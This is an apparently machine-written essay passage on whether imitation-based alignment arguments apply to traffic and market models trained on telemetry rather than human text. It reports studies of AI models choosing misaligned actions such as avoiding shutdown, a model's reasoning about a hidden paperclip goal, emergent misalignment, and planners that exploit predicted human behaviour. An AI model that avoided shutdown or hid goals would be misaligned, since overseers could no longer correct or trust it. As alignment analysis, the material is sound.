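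*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why the first premise holds for language models. Pretraining turns an observation that the next letter is "a" into a tendency to output "a" in the same context. People don't learn to speak this way. Hearing someone talk improves a person's predictions of sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth muscles, and there is no simple way to convert the predictions into commands. A pretrained language model also copies without wanting anything, whereas people copy others because they want to and may avoid copying someone they despise.

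This mechanism requires only that the recorded events have the same form as the model's actions, so it doesn't depend on text. Order flow meets this condition as well as text does, because a program can send a predicted order straight to an exchange. To use a predicted change in a car's position, engineers also need to calculate the steering and braking that would produce it. A predicted radar return is only what a sensor would receive, so a drone would need an autopilot to follow the predicted track. The first premise therefore holds for many of these models, as long as "behave as people do" means only driving or trading as people do.

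### Predicting drunks without getting drunk

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, argue that producing human behaviour doesn't make a model human inside. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she has no reason to get drunk herself. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse one customer with another.

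They add that good reasoning under uncertainty often keeps track of several possibilities instead of acting out one of them. At the junction, for example, the ideal predictor gives turning a probability of 87 per cent after two seconds of braking. No driver needs to be 87 per cent sure of turning, because each may already have a definite plan.

People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a basic structure, which a language model doesn't share with people. A traffic model doesn't share it either. The agents that used Self Other-Modeling could predict others this way because they had learned the same games in similar ways, but a traffic model has no experience of driving to draw on.

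One answer is that the Assistant's traits may matter more than what the underlying network is like. Marks and colleagues consider a range of views about the network. At one extreme, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes of its own.

Reported tests of Claude models give evidence against both extremes. Given a request for a poem without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. This looks more like ordinary prediction than an agent pursuing hidden aims. But in another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one that it disliked. Asked to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant, the model chose the outcome leading to the task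 it liked 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text outside the Assistant's lines.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is less worrying for language models if the Assistant governs their behaviour. The same reassurance applies to traffic and market models only if they also contain a character whose values govern what they do, and nobody has found such a character in them.

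### Values that a vehicle track can show

Byrnes thinks the second premise holds for current language models because people who are kind in internet text usually aren't preparing to betray the other person. A model that copies such text therefore mostly produces kindness that lasts. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes similarly says imitators aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

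Records of driving also contain considerate behaviour, such as stopping for pedestrians, and a model can copy it. But a driver may stop out of concern for the pedestrian or out of fear of prosecution, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the tracks can't be used to determine which. Text doesn't resolve this either, because people can lie about their reasons. Still, text contains many explanations of why it is wrong to hurt people, which a model can apply to situations unrelated to driving.

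The second premise is even weaker for markets, because order flow contains few examples of kindness for a model to copy. Battlefield data may show people trying to deceive and kill one another, and a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same. Byrnes's reassurance therefore depends on which people the data record and what they were doing.

### Documents about AI

According to Byrnes, later training mostly chooses among behaviours that a language model already learned in pretraining. He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The probability of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, and 30 per cent after all later training. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the improvement. (Byrnes puts its share at 99 per cent, but calls the example a guess.)

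He also says that selection by human ratings can remove rude or incoherent answers but can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that comes before a betrayal, because the two look the same at the time. Training that rewards success at difficult tasks may then make the second kind more common.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. They asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

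| Material about AI | Questions covered by the added documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training data. Thousands of them described situations like those in the first set of questions, so the second column is a better test of whether the effect generalises. The documents about aligned AI still had a large effect there, while those about misaligned AI had none.

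The effect of the aligned documents survived later training. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with those documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model with extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary model after later training. Tice and colleagues did not test newer methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their models also only chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in a long task.

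Developers of traffic and market models can't use this method. The documents worked because a language model can learn from a description of an AI and then act as described when told that it is an AI. Marks and colleagues give a simpler example. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Vehicle tracks can include examples of careful driving, but not a statement that AI drivers are careful.

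As a partial substitute, developers could label some tracks as coming from driverless cars, make sure those tracks show careful driving, and use the same label when running the model. This might select a careful type of driver, but there is no obvious reason it would teach the model anything about shutdown or deception.

The third premise therefore holds in a limited form, since later training can select among driving styles. It is less clear whether the traits within each style are linked, as a persona's traits are. Researchers could test this by training a traffic model to run red lights and then checking whether it also follows other cars too closely. If the model represents reckless drivers as a type, training it on one bad habit should produce others, much as training language models on insecure code led them to misbehave in other ways. If every vehicle that ran a red light in the training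 data were instead labelled as an ambulance, the effect on other habits should be smaller, because an ambulance has a good reason to run the light.

### The optimists' replies

Some optimists rely less on the human-like qualities of language models. In their essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argue that developers can control all of an AI's inputs, run the same experiment many times, and change its weights directly. They expect that if an AI were secretly planning to harm people, training would dismantle the circuits involved and reuse them to improve performance.

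Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that many of these points hold only for AI trained like current language models. He expects future AI to keep learning while it works, so the results of an experiment on it may no longer hold once it has learned more. The optimists answer that their case depends on developers being able to adjust the network directly, which they could also do with other kinds of AI.

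If this answer is right, it also applies to telemetry predictors. Engineers can inspect and retrain a traffic model as easily as a language model of the same size, and most traffic models don't keep learning on the road. So the optimists' argument from control still applies to models that aren't trained on text people wrote, though the argument from human values mostly doesn't. But developers can train a model only for what they can measure. The realism scores for simulated traffic miss some badly timed braking, and nobody has a validated probe for harmful goals in such a model.

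Another reply is that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that optimists would say this about language models. The self-play drivers offer some support for a version of this outside text, because they drove more like people after training on a little human data. This is evidence that imitation can change how an agent pursues a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent adopted anyone's values. The human influence might also fade with much more training on rewards.

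### Predictors with nothing to act on a goal

A predictor without human values may also lack human ambitions. Marks and colleagues describe persona simulation as a general ability to produce agents, which later training can adapt to new goals. Some of the characters a language model can produce are dangerous. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Vehicle tracks contain no such stories, so a model trained only on them may have nothing that later training could turn into a scheming agent.

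The risk then comes mainly from the systems that people build around the predictor. Byrnes says an AI can achieve something difficult either by imitating people who know how to do it or by searching for actions that bring about a target outcome. He expects the second kind of AI to be ruthless by default, because the search will use any means that works unless the designers find a way to prevent it.

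A system of the second kind can contain an excellent model of people without sharing their values. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, but doesn't start wanting to queue unless they also want ice cream. Similarly, a planner could use a traffic model to learn that most drivers brake when someone cuts in, and then cut in more often.

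Weis and colleagues' agents chose actions using a formula that can shift from imitation to reward-seeking as β, the weight on expected reward, increases. Suppose a model predicts that a human driver would wait 95 per cent of the time and cut in 5 per cent of the time, and that the planner's expected reward for cutting in is one point higher than for waiting. With the model's prediction unchanged, the planner cuts in 5 per cent of the time when β is zero, as the human would, 51 per cent when β is 3, and more than 95 per cent when β is 6.

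Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI alignment, argued in a public presentation that language models are safe because they are only simulators, and that a little more training would probably leave them safe. He later said that this was wrong. The argument is similarly weak for a traffic model, because the predictor may have no goals while a short piece of planning code supplies one.
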